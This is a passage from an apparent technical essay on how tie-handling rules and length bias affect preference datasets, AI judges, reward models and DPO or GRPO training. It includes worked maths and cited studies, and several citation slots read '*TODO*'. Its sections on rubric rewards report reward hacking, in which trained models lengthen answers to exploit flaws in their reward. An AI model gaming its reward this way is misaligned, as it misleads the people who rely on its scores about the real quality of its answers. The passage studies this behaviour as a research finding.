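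Meta later discarded weak preferences, at least for DPO. According to the Llama 3 report, as quoted by Chen and colleagues, the developers kept pairs in which the chosen response was "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs of similar responses. This keeps annotators' preference for longer responses in near-ties out of the training data, but it also means those pairs can't be used as balanced labels.

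### How scores become pairs

Many datasets start from scores instead of direct comparisons. UltraFeedback has four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts, with quality scores from GPT-4. The score in *TODO* is a weighted combination of helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well an answer expresses its confidence, so two answers can get the same score for different reasons.

Suppose a judge grades the two bread replies from 1 to 5. Both get 5 for correctness. The long reply gets 5 for helpfulness because the judge likes its bulleted list, while the short one gets 4. For clarity the grades are the other way round, 5 for the short reply and 4 for the long one. These grades can produce any result:

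| Conversion rule | Short reply | Long reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| Plain average | 4.67 | 4.67 | Tie |
| Average with helpfulness counted twice | 4.50 | 4.75 | Long reply wins |
| The same, but the gap must be at least 0.5 | 4.50 | 4.75 | No pair |
| Correctness, then clarity if correctness ties | 5, then 5 | 5, then 4 | Short reply wins |

The developer who chooses the weights therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, whether the long reply is labeled the winner in the reward model's training data. If the judge tends to give long replies extra credit for helpfulness, counting helpfulness twice will favor long replies across the dataset.

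When a prompt has more than two answers, the share of ties also depends on which answers the developer pairs. Suppose four answers score 8.5, 8.5, 7.0 and 6.0. Using every combination gives six pairs, one of which is a tie (17%). Pairing the best answer with the worst gives no tie, though the developer must choose which of the two 8.5s to use. Pairing one of the 8.5s with another answer at random gives a tie a third of the time.

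Choosing at random between the two best answers is harmless on average, because neither has an advantage. Taking whichever comes first in the file is riskier. If the file always lists one model's answers first, these choices will favor that model's style regardless of quality.

According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of Alibaba's Qwen2 models used the best-against-worst approach, sampling several responses to each prompt and using a reward model to pick the most and least preferred for DPO. This usually creates a wide gap in score, but it can go wrong when all the responses are equally good. If the reward model has a positive length weight and nothing else separates the responses, the longest becomes the winner and the shortest becomes the loser.

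The selection also makes the difference in length unusually large. If lengths are normally distributed, two random responses differ by an average of 1.1 standard deviations, while the longest and shortest of 32 differ by about 4.1. Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations per sentence, though they ranked them with a translation metric. Pairing the best-scored response with the worst can therefore remove ties from the dataset while turning groups of equally good answers into strong training signals about length. Discarding prompts with small score gaps would help only if length had not created the gaps.

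Converting scores into preference pairs can also hide ties. A widely used version of UltraFeedback stores each pair as one chosen and one rejected answer. *TODO* prints an example in which GPT-4 gave both answers 8.5. Both say that Ninette de Valois was a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet, but only the chosen answer ends with the line "Confidence: 95%". DPO will make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, although GPT-4 scored them equally. One such pair hardly matters, but if the conversion often favoured answers with a confidence line, the model would learn to add one.

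A newer approach keeps the criteria separate until the last step. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI judge that writes criteria for each pair of answers based on how they differ in meaning. The judge scores the pair on each criterion from −2 to 2, with 0 for equal, and a separate program takes the weighted average. During reinforcement learning, the judge compares each new answer with one drawn from the same group, and a tie gives the new answer a score of 0.

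When two replies tie on correctness, the other criteria decide the result. Suppose the bread replies tie on correctness, which has a weight of 3. The long reply scores +1 for structure (weight 1) and −1 for concision (weight 2). Its weighted average is $(0 + 1 - 2)/6 = -0.17$, so the short reply wins narrowly. If concision also had a weight of 1, the replies would tie overall.

This weighted average works like a second criterion when correctness ties, but otherwise the minor criteria can outweigh correctness. A long reply that scored −1 for correctness, with a weight of 3, and +2 on each of two minor criteria, with a weight of 1 each, would average $(-3+2+2)/5 = 0.2$ and win despite being less correct. A strict second criterion would prevent this. Jia and colleagues add separate checks for things a program can verify, such as word limits and correct final answers, and these can act as a veto.

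### Verdicts that change with the order

A common remedy for position bias in AI judges is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. An answer wins if the judge picks it both times, and the pair counts as a tie if the judge picks a different answer each time.

The rule removes the advantage of going first but does nothing about a preference for length. Let $m$ be the judge's margin for the long reply and $b$ the bonus for appearing first. The judge picks the long reply with probability $\sigma(m+b)$ when it comes first and $\sigma(m-b)$ when it comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, the odds that the long reply wins a decided pair are

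$$\frac{\sigma(m+b)\,\sigma(m-b)}{\sigma(-m-b)\,\sigma(-m+b)} = e^{2m}.$$

Among pairs where the judge gives the same answer both times, the position bonus cancels and the margin doubles. For example, if two replies are equally good and the judge's preference for length gives $m = 1$, with no position bias, the judge picks the long reply 73% of the time when asked once. When asked twice, it picks the long reply both times in 53% of pairs, picks the short one both times in 7%, and gives different answers in 39%. The long reply therefore wins 88% of the pairs where the two answers agree.

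A developer who gets verdicts on each pair in both orders and drops the pairs whose verdicts conflict would correct for position, but the resulting dataset would favor long replies more than one with a single verdict per pair. Counting each conflict as half a win for each reply brings the long reply's share back to 73%.

A verdict that changes when the answers are swapped also doesn't establish that they are equal. If one answer is better by a margin of 1 but being shown first adds 3, the judge changes its verdict 87% of the time. Treating all those pairs as ties would teach the reward model to ignore a real difference. It would help to know how often the judge picked the first answer, because a high rate suggests that the ties come from position bias.

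### How arenas count ties

On public arenas such as Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two models and vote for a winner, a tie, or "both are bad." A user might be happy with either answer when they are tied, but with neither when both are bad. A Bradley–Terry ranking can't represent this difference, because it depends only on the difference between the two models' scores. If both kinds of vote count as half a win for each model, they pull the scores together by the same amount.

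Leaving ties out changes the ranking as well. Suppose one model wins 60% of the votes that name a winner, and 29.4% of all votes are ties. Without the ties, its lead is about 70 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use and many model rankings have borrowed. With half a win for each model, its share of the credit falls to 57% and its lead to about 49 points. The order of these two models stays the same, but the gap shrinks by almost a third. (Adjusting a ranking for answer length is a separate step.)

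Nakano and colleagues counted each tie as half a win when they evaluated WebGPT. Their best model's 56% preference rate over human-written answers includes those half wins. Leaving out the ties would move the rate further above 50%, so the same votes can produce different preference rates under different tie rules.

### How common ties are

*TODO* counts ties in three datasets. In UltraFeedback, 17.0% of about 383,000 pairs have identical scores, compared with 12.1% in its two-way version. In a published set of Chatbot Arena conversations, 29.4% of votes are ties, but this figure is not broken down into ordinary ties and "both bad". The table lists these counts alongside the documented rules.

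| Rule | Source | What the rater or judge records | Tie share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced label | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Either clip, equally good, or impossible to compare (discarded) | – |
| Balanced label | Nakano and colleagues, 2021 | Better, worse or equally good | – |
| Forced choice with a strength rating | *Llama 2*, 2023 | A winner and one of four strengths | At least about 11% "negligibly better / unsure" in the safety test set (inferred) |
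| Forced choice when converting scores | Two-way UltraFeedback, counted in *TODO*, 2024 | GPT-4 quality scores | 12.1% |
| Discard | Llama 3, quoted by Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Strength of preference | – |
| Best against worst | Qwen2, quoted by Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Reward-model scores | – |
| Tie as its own outcome | *TODO*, 2024 | GPT-4 scores, with equal scores counted as ties | 17.0% of all UltraFeedback pairs |
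| Weighted criteria | Jia and colleagues, 2026 | −2 to 2 on each criterion | – |

These shares measure different things. An UltraFeedback tie requires two identical scores, so 8.5 against 8.4 would count as a strict preference even if no reader could see a difference. A Chatbot Arena tie is a person's decision that neither answer deserves the vote. The difference between 17.0% and 29.4% is therefore weak evidence about whether people find ties more often than GPT-4 does. Shares in experimental training sets are even weaker evidence of how often ties occur naturally, because researchers often fix them in advance. The UltraFeedback samples in *TODO* contain 0, 10, 20 or 30% ties by design, and Chen and colleagues built one tied translation pair for every clear one.

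At least two preference datasets with ties marked by human raters are publicly available. Raters for WebGPT used an "equally good" option in 2021, and its developers released a dataset of comparisons. The Chatbot Arena votes that *TODO* analysed in 2024 also contain ties. Chen and colleagues therefore went too far when they wrote in September 2024 that no substantial preference dataset with annotated ties existed. They also wrote that annotation guidelines usually excluded ties.

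The complaint about guidelines has more support. Llama 2's annotators had to pick one response, and its loss could not have used a tie. Even a dataset that began with ties can lose them when someone reuses it. Meta lists 13,333 WebGPT comparisons in its training data, while Nakano and colleagues collected 21,500. Removing ties could explain part of the gap, but so could a public release that was smaller than the original dataset. Chen and colleagues suspect that forcing raters to choose has also made preference data look more like the Bradley–Terry model than it otherwise would.

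The available human ties are of limited use for studying length because the raters judged answers overall. If a rater likes long answers, a tie may mean that the shorter answer was slightly better but the rater preferred the other's length. A dataset suited to the bread pair would record a tie on correctness separately from the rater's overall preference. Meta's safety data have roughly this form, with a safe-or-unsafe label next to the preference.

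The published shares of ties are large enough for the choice of tie rule to matter. Under the small-margin theory in the previous section, if the two responses differ in length as much in ties as in strict pairs, balanced labels would cut the length weight by at least 17% with UltraFeedback's share of ties and by at least 29% with Chatbot Arena's. These figures are predictions about an idealised model. A training report can show that a laboratory discarded its ties or split them evenly, but measuring the effect of that decision takes at least two training runs that differ only in the tie rule.

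Anyone who wants to run that comparison needs to know which pairs were ties. *TODO* could count the hidden ties in the two-way version of UltraFeedback because the scores were still available. Keeping the original scores, strength ratings or swapped verdicts takes almost no effort and lets later developers apply a different rule for ties.

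## Whether people, AI judges and reward models favour length when quality is close

"Raters like long answers" can mean that longer answers win more than half of all comparisons, that the longer of two equally good answers wins more than half the time, or that length alone decides the winner whenever quality is equal.

One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. In an earlier example, raters responded to quality alone and the longer answer still won 70% of strict pairs, because better answers tended to be longer. There can also be a preference for length at equal quality when length decides only a small share of ties. Suppose length settles a share $d$ of ties and a coin toss settles the rest. The longer answer then wins $(1+d)/2$ of the ties, so a 60% win rate would mean that length settled only a fifth of them.

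### Lawyers comparing legal work

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how lawyers judge answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a first client interview. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality by prompting it for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six dimensions, including analytical depth and precision. Fifty-one practising lawyers made 1,530 pairwise choices, with no option to call a tie. They picked the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time.

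The higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, and an excellent answer was typically twice as long as an intermediate one. So although longer answers won about two-thirds of the time, the lawyers may have been rewarding better analysis, extra words or both.

The size of the length gap made little difference. The higher-level answer won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps (3 to 337 words) and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest (962 to 3,171 words). If lawyers had rewarded every extra word, the rate should have risen more. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was.

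The researchers then reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent answer and had Claude rewrite the weaker one to be longer by the same number of words it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the rewritten answer would have about 1,400. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs.

| Excellent answer compared with | Judgments | Its win rate when longer | Its win rate when shorter |
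|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate answer | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good answer | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Either | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop was 26.7 points, with a 95% interval from 11 to 41. Yang and colleagues split it with a simple model, in which $Q$ stands for everything but length and $L$ for length:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

Solving for the two unknowns gives 13.3 points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$. By this estimate, length accounts for about 66% of the excellent answers' original lead over chance, with an interval of roughly 43% to 94%.

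For ties, where $Q$ is zero, the same model roughly estimates that the longer answer would win 63% of the time, with an interval from 56% to 71%. That is a clear preference for length, but it would mean that length decided only about 27% of ties. The 63% rate is also close to the 66% break-even rate for forced choices in the earlier 1,000-pair example, so it is unclear whether using these lawyers' choices on ties would be better or worse than dropping the ties.

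Yang and colleagues warn that the experiment doesn't isolate length bias. Claude may have used the additional words for useful analysis, and rewriting an answer can change its quality in other ways. A useful control would have been a rewrite of the weaker answer at its original length. If that version had also gained votes, the rewriting would have explained part of the drop.

The results give little sign that length matters more as quality gets closer. Length accounts for 65% of the excellent answers' lead over intermediate ones and 68% of their lead over good ones, which were closer to them in quality. However, the good answers were also closer in length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of closer quality.

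The lawyers' judgments also depended heavily on the question they were asked. In half of their tasks, they scored the answers against a rubric, a checklist of criteria with points for each. Under the rubrics, the higher-level answer won only 54.2% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. That answer was nearly always the longer one, so the advantage of long answers almost disappeared too. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. The rubrics may have missed real differences in quality, or length may have influenced the direct comparisons. The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes over a direct comparison and 4.7 over a rubric, and Yang and colleagues think the faster judgments may partly reflect shortcuts such as favouring the longer output.

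A tie button might also have changed the result. Meta's reward models were only about as accurate as chance on the choices that Llama 2's annotators marked "unsure". This is weak evidence against a preference as strong as 63% in those choices, but the tasks were very different.

### AI judges

When Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check their quality levels, it preferred excellent answers to good ones in 69 of 100 comparisons and good answers to intermediate ones in 67. Those rates are close to the lawyers' and have the same weakness, because the preferred answer was nearly always longer. The researchers ran the length reversal only with people.

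GPT-5.4 judged long answers less favourably when it scored them with the legal rubrics. Higher-level answers earned more points for their content but lost more for faults such as invented or irrelevant material, and the deductions offset the gains.

AI judges can prefer much shorter answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical questions. By the end of training, its answers were nearly three times as long. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared answers from before and after training, without a rubric and with each pair shown in both orders. They preferred the earlier, shorter answers on 78.4% of prompts.

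These judges had instructions that worked against length. The prompt asked them to score conciseness along with completeness, factual correctness, relevance and safety, and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. The average conciseness score fell from 5.7 to 2.8 on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness also fell, from 4.9 to 4.0, so the longer answers may have lost because they were worse. A judge's apparent preference for length can therefore depend on its instructions and on what the extra words contain, but this result doesn't show how the same judge would rate two equally good answers.

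### What length-adjusted rankings measure

Most comparisons between models come from ordinary use or standard prompts, where nobody has controlled the length of the answers. Two well-known rankings try to remove the effect of length afterwards. In AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues added a length-controlled version, which fits a regression to the verdicts and predicts the win rate for answers of equal length. Chatbot Arena's style adjustment does something similar with human votes, and also adjusts for formatting such as headings, lists and bold type.

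In their simplest form, both methods add a length term to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma\,\ell).$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $\ell$ is how much longer A's response is than B's, and $\gamma$ is the estimated effect of length. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths. AlpacaEval's version also accounts for the difficulty of each instruction, and it counts a very large length gap as little more than a moderate one.

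For example, suppose model A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with model B. A's answer is longer in 80 of them and wins 65% of those. It is shorter in the other 20 and wins 40%. With $\ell$ coded as +1 or −1, as in the 1,000-pair example, half the sum of the two log-odds gives A a lead in strength of 0.11, and half the difference gives a $\gamma$ of 0.51. At equal length, A would win only 53% of the time, because the length term accounts for most of its lead.

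Whether A deserved to lose that credit depends on what the extra length contained. Suppose voters care only about quality, and each unit of length adds $c$ to an answer's quality because the writer uses it for relevant detail. The margin is then $\theta_A - \theta_B + c\,\ell$, and the regression gives $\gamma = c$. The length effect is positive even though no voter likes length for its own sake, so the adjustment would penalise A for useful detail.

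The adjustment also assumes that length has the same effect on every prompt, apart from the allowances built into the formula. But extra detail may help in a legal memo and be a nuisance when the user asks for one prime number. The estimate also depends on variation in the length gap, because if A's answers were always longer than B's by the same amount, A's strength could not be separated from the effect of length using the votes between them.

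For ties, $\gamma$ is more relevant than the adjusted ranking. In the example, it implies that the longer answer would win 63% of comparisons between two models of equal strength. That is not the same as its win rate in ties, because two models can be equally strong on average even if their answers to almost every prompt differ in quality.

### Reward models

Unlike a person with a tie button, a reward model almost always scores one response higher than the other. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, examined five strong reward models in detail and found exact score ties in fewer than 1.2% of pairs on every test but one. The exception was one model that tied 15 of 240 pairs in which only the gender of a pronoun changed. Many of the other verdicts meant very little. When the researchers rescored the same pronoun pairs with a different batch size,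 which affects only rounding, between 2% and 20% of the verdicts changed.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how length affects such verdicts when the question and the final answer stay the same. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produce three solutions to each one:

- an incorrect solution, averaging 184 words;
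- a concise correct solution, averaging 171 words;
- a verbose correct solution, averaging 477 words, which the model made by rewriting the concise one.

Each reward model then compared the incorrect solution with one of the correct solutions. A model with no length bias should pick the correct solution equally often in both cases.

| Reward model | Accuracy with concise correct solution | Accuracy with verbose correct solution | Change in points |
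|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant, 2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The old DeBERTa model comes closest to deciding ties by length. When the solutions were of similar length, it picked the correct one no more often than chance, so every pair was in effect a tie for it. When one solution was much longer, it picked the longer one 84% of the time. By the formula at the start of this section, length decided about two-thirds of those pairs.

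The four newer models favour shorter answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. In 44% of pairs, the AllenAI model preferred a wrong solution to a school maths problem over a correct 477-word one. It is reasonable to mark down a solution of that length, but harder to defend preferring a wrong one.

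Fein and colleagues didn't have the models compare the two correct solutions directly, so the table doesn't give a win rate for ties. But the incorrect solution was the same in both comparisons, so a fall in accuracy means that padding generally lowered the correct solution's score relative to the incorrect one's. The small model that wrote the padding may also have introduced mistakes or clumsy explanations, which a good reward model should penalise.

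Across the answers in RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.37 for the AllenAI model, 0.27 for Skywork Llama 8B and 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. The scores of all three tended to rise with length, but two of the models penalised padding in the maths test, so a simple correlation can misrepresent whether a model favours long answers.

The correlation misleads partly because it mixes answers to different prompts, whose scores are not comparable. If a reward model gives high scores to every answer about tax law, and those answers are also long, the correlation rises without affecting how the model ranks answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues also measured correlations within prompts, using 64 answers to each. Their absolute values averaged only 0.10 on AlpacaEval prompts and 0.08 on the maths problems.

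Length can still affect a reward model's preference when the model has little other basis for choosing. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested five reward models on pairs of short scenarios, asking which was more pleasant for the person involved. With the original prompt, the models were right in only 42% to 59% of pairs. All five tended to prefer the longer scenario, and each extra token raised a scenario's log-odds of being preferred by 0.07 to 0.14. If two scenarios were otherwise evenly matched, five extra tokens would raise one's chance of being preferred from 50% to between 58% and 66%.

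In another of their tests, the models had a clearer reason to choose, because one sentence continued a short text sensibly, though it contained a stereotype, and the other was irrelevant. Four of the five models preferred the relevant sentence in 87–95% of pairs. Relevant sentences were longer on average, but adjusting for length changed the log-odds of preferring them by at most 0.11, and those log-odds were about 2 to 3 for these four models. Replacing the irrelevant sentences with others of matching length didn't reverse any model's preference.

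The contrast fits the idea that length matters most when a model detects little difference in quality. But the two tests differ in many other ways, and the longer scenarios may have described more pleasant things. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez rewrote the prompt to ask for a pleasant situation, accuracy rose to between 69% and 79%. If the preference for longer scenarios came from difficulty distinguishing quality, it should have shrunk under the new prompt, which would be easy to check.

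Expressions of doubt, like length, can override correctness. Fein and colleagues also tested correct answers that opened with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". The phrase lowered the newer reward models' accuracy by 23 to 31 points, averaged across four sets of questions. For three of the four models, this drop was larger than the one padding caused in the maths test.

### Why passing a test on ties may not be enough

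The "Ties" subset of *RewardBench 2* compares how much scores vary among correct answers with the gap between correct and incorrect answers. Wide variation among correct answers would show that some incidental feature affects the scores, but not whether that feature is length.

A narrow spread among the scores of correct answers is a good sign when a reward model is used to choose between right and wrong answers, but less so when it is used for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. Suppose a reward model gives two short correct answers 9.0, two long correct answers 9.6 and an incorrect answer 3.0. It passes easily, because the lowest correct score is 6.0 above the incorrect one, while the correct scores differ by at most 0.6.

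If GRPO samples all five answers, the long correct ones get an advantage of 0.62 and the short correct ones 0.38. The incorrect answer gets −1.99, so correctness affects the advantage far more than length does. But if the language model has stopped making the mistake, the group contains only the four correct answers, and their rewards have an average of 9.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The long answers now get +1 and the short ones −1, the same advantages that GRPO would give to right and wrong answers with rewards of 1 and 0.

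As a language model gets better at a task, more of its training signal can come from small differences between correct answers. Those differences needn't involve length, and a reward model that penalises padding would train the language model to give shorter answers. A test of reward models for this kind of training should therefore report how the scores of correct answers vary with length, as well as whether the spread of those scores is smaller than the gap between correct and wrong answers.

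### Whether length dominates training

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues trained language models with PPO in three settings and found that most of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the starting models. They measured that improvement with simulated preferences from AI judges, so the judges' own preference for longer answers may have contributed.

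That finding does not necessarily apply to current reward models. The DeBERTa model that Fein and colleagues tested is of the same generation and, as expected, has a strong preference for length, but the newer models in the same test penalise padding.

Even so, answers can grow a great deal in training. *MiniMax-M1* described length bias appearing during reinforcement learning despite earlier checks. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* describes such growth as a critical failure mode of reinforcement learning that can become explosive when a language model exploits flaws in its reward. Even a weak preference for length can add up over training. If reward and length are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.10 within a prompt, the highest-scoring of 64 answers will be only about a quarter of a standard deviation longer than average. But reinforcement learning repeats this selection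 thousands of times, each time with a model that already writes slightly longer answers.

Rubric rewards can lengthen answers even when the judge does not favour length. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their medical model with GRPO, using an AI verifier to check each answer against a list of criteria. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. Average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training.

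About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. Measured by weight, the answers met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria for avoiding faults, down from 51.6%.

Such a rubric can favour a longer but worse answer. For example, it might have ten equally weighted criteria, nine that each require a particular fact and one that requires the answer to contain no false statements. A short answer with four of the facts and no false statements scores 0.5. A longer answer with six of the facts and three false statements scores 0.6. The second and third false statements don't lower its score further, because the first already lost the point.

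In this example, one answer scored strictly higher on the rubric, so a tie rule would not have applied. The problem is what the primary label measures.

Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the presence criteria tended to be longer, with a correlation of 0.53. The correlation was close to zero for criteria about avoiding faults. Mahmoud and colleagues do not claim that the balance of the rubrics caused the growth in length. They ran each training configuration once and did not try a rubric with different weights, which would be the natural test.

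Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the model on HealthBench, a set of medical questions where 22.5% of the rubric weight is for avoiding faults. Answers there grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of nearly 3. They describe the weaker effects on HealthBench as consistent with its more balanced rubrics. But the model had never trained on those rubrics, so they cannot have affected the length of its answers. The difference more likely comes from the questions.

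Reinforcement learning can make answers longer or shorter, depending on the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compares three ways of training a model that reasons about sound. Under ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only correctness, answers shrank almost to nothing because the model could earn the reward without writing out its reasoning. With a rubric-based reward and no length penalty, answers grew without limit. Adding the penalty kept their length stable.

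### When the extra words are useful

The main objection to calling any of this length bias is that longer answers often contain more information. The medical study partly supports this, since the extra text wasn't all padding. As the trained model's answers grew longer, the AI judges' average completeness score rose from 4.6 to 5.6. Answers that met more presence criteria also made more factual claims, both true and false, but the share that were false did not change. The judges still scored the longer answers lower overall, at 3.9 instead of 4.9, so by their scores the extra content was not worth including on balance.

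*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports that subtracting a length penalty from the reward lowered task performance at every strength tried. When the researchers instead multiplied the reward by a length factor, task reward kept rising steadily. At least some of the damage therefore came from the way they applied the penalty, rather than from shortening the responses.

Answering the objection properly requires changing length and content separately. For the bread question, a researcher could write three replies:

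- a 40-word reply with the basic explanation;
- a 150-word reply with the same facts and nothing new;
- a 150-word reply that also explains why a warm kitchen speeds up rising and why salt slows it down.

If raters prefer the padded reply to the short one, additional facts can't be the reason. Length can't explain a preference for the informative reply over the padded one. All three replies should have the same formatting and come from the same writer or model, because rewriting only the long ones would introduce other differences. Raters should see each pair in both orders and judge correctness separately from which reply they would rather read.

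Yang and colleagues changed length but let the content change with it. Fein and colleagues kept the final answer the same, but their verbose solutions added explanation and context, and they did not test any reward model on a direct comparison between the verbose and concise solutions. Both designs would need only modest changes to test for a preference for length when quality is close.

It would also help to show the same pairs to two groups of people, only one of which has a tie button. At the 63% rate estimated for the lawyers, the longer of two equally good answers would get 26 more votes than the shorter one in every hundred forced choices. Much of that lead would disappear in the group with the tie button if it came from raters who saw no difference and chose by length. Raters who found the longer answer more useful would still choose it, and a rule for handling ties would not apply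 to those pairs.

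## Experiments that give the tie its own outcome in the model

When raters can declare a tie, each comparison has three possible outcomes, and the models of Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) assign a probability to each.

### Two formulas with room for a tie

Rao and Kupper turn the smallest difference that a judge can perceive into a threshold, $\log \nu$. An answer wins only if its lead clears the threshold, and anything smaller is a tie:

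$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(m - \log\nu), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-m - \log\nu),$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2 - 1)\,\sigma(m-\log\nu)\,\sigma(-m-\log\nu).$$

The tie parameter $\nu$ is at least 1, and at exactly 1 the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry.

Davidson wanted to keep a property of Bradley–Terry that this threshold destroys, namely that the odds of a win against a loss equal $e^m$. He also wanted the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. With a tie parameter $\delta$, this gives

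$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{D}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\delta e^{-m/2}}{D}, \qquad P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{-m}}{D},$$

where $D = 1 + e^{-m} + 2\delta e^{-m/2}$. Chen and colleagues assume that equally good answers tie half the time, which means setting $\nu = 3$ and $\delta = 1$. The table shows the chances of a win, a tie and a loss for answer A at those settings.

| Margin | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
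|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 1 | 48%, 42%, 11% | 39%, 47%, 14% |
| 2 | 71%, 25%, 4% | 53%, 39%, 7% |

At a margin of 2, the odds of a win against a loss are 7.4 to 1 in Davidson's model, the same as in Bradley–Terry. In Rao and Kupper's model they are 16.5 to 1, because the threshold turns a larger share of the weaker answer's wins into ties than of the stronger answer's.

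### How hard a tie pulls on the margin

Under Rao–Kupper, the slope of the loss for a win is $-\sigma(\log\nu - m)$. It is negative at every margin, so training on a win always pushes the margin up. The slope for a tie is

$$\sigma(m + \log\nu) - \sigma(\log\nu - m),$$

which is zero at a margin of zero, positive above it and negative below it. Training on a tie therefore pulls the margin toward zero from either side, as a balanced label does, but with a different force:

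| Treatment of the tie | Pull at margin 1 | Pull at margin 2 | Limit at large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced label | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| Rao–Kupper, $\nu = 3$ | 0.37 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Davidson, $\delta = 1$ | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.5 |

Rao–Kupper pulls the two answers' rewards together most strongly because its formula for a tie multiplies two win probabilities. In the loss, a tie therefore counts as a full win for each answer, with a handicap of $\log\nu$, whereas a balanced label counts it as half a win for each.

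Davidson's model appears to pull the margins of tied pairs toward zero only weakly, but it also resists large margins weakly in general. With $\delta = 1$, the probability of a win is $\sigma(m/2)^2$ and the probability of a tie is $2\,\sigma(m/2)\,\sigma(-m/2)$. The loss is then, apart from a constant, twice the balanced-label loss at half the margin, so the two methods are equivalent up to scale at this setting. In DPO, where the margin is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, training with Davidson's model at a given $\beta$ is therefore equivalent to using balanced labels at half that $\beta$.

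In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, Davidson's model makes both weights twice as large as balanced labels do, so the length weight is still 28% of the quality weight. With Rao–Kupper, adding the 200 ties cuts the length weight by 46%, from 0.84 to 0.45, compared with a 34% cut for balanced labels. This leaves the length weight at 19% of the quality weight. The formula itself accounts for some of this low ratio, since Rao–Kupper already gives 36% without any ties, compared with 44% for Bradley–Terry.

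### Ties in translation and summarization

Chen and colleagues tested both models inside DPO. For translation, they sampled from the multilingual model BLOOMZ-mt-7b and ranked the results with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human reference. For each sentence, they used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tie. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 of each for French to English.

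They compared four ways of training: ordinary DPO on the clear pairs; ordinary DPO on clear pairs and ties, with BLEURT deciding the winner of each tie; and each of the two tie models on the same mixture. The clearest result concerns the margins that the trained models gave to new Chinese–English pairs, with $\beta$ at 0.1:

| Training | Average margin on clear pairs | Standard deviation on ties | Ratio |
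|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary DPO, with forced ties | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Rao–Kupper, with ties | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Davidson, with ties | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

A model trained only on clear pairs gave huge margins, in either direction, to translations of nearly equal quality. Forced ties shrank all the margins without improving the ratio. Both tie models brought the ratio down to about 0.4. The spread on ties measures how far incidental features can separate the scores of equal answers, so this is the paper's most relevant measurement for length, although it doesn't identify the features. Because of the equivalence above, the Davidson result is also evidence for balanced labels.

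It is unclear why the forced ties failed, since in earlier theory a winner drawn at random has the same average effect as a balanced label. The cause may be noise, with each forced tie pushing a model with billions of parameters in some arbitrary direction and the pushes not averaging out. Or tiny differences in BLEURT may correlate with some feature that the model can learn. Drawing the tied winners at random would help to distinguish these explanations.

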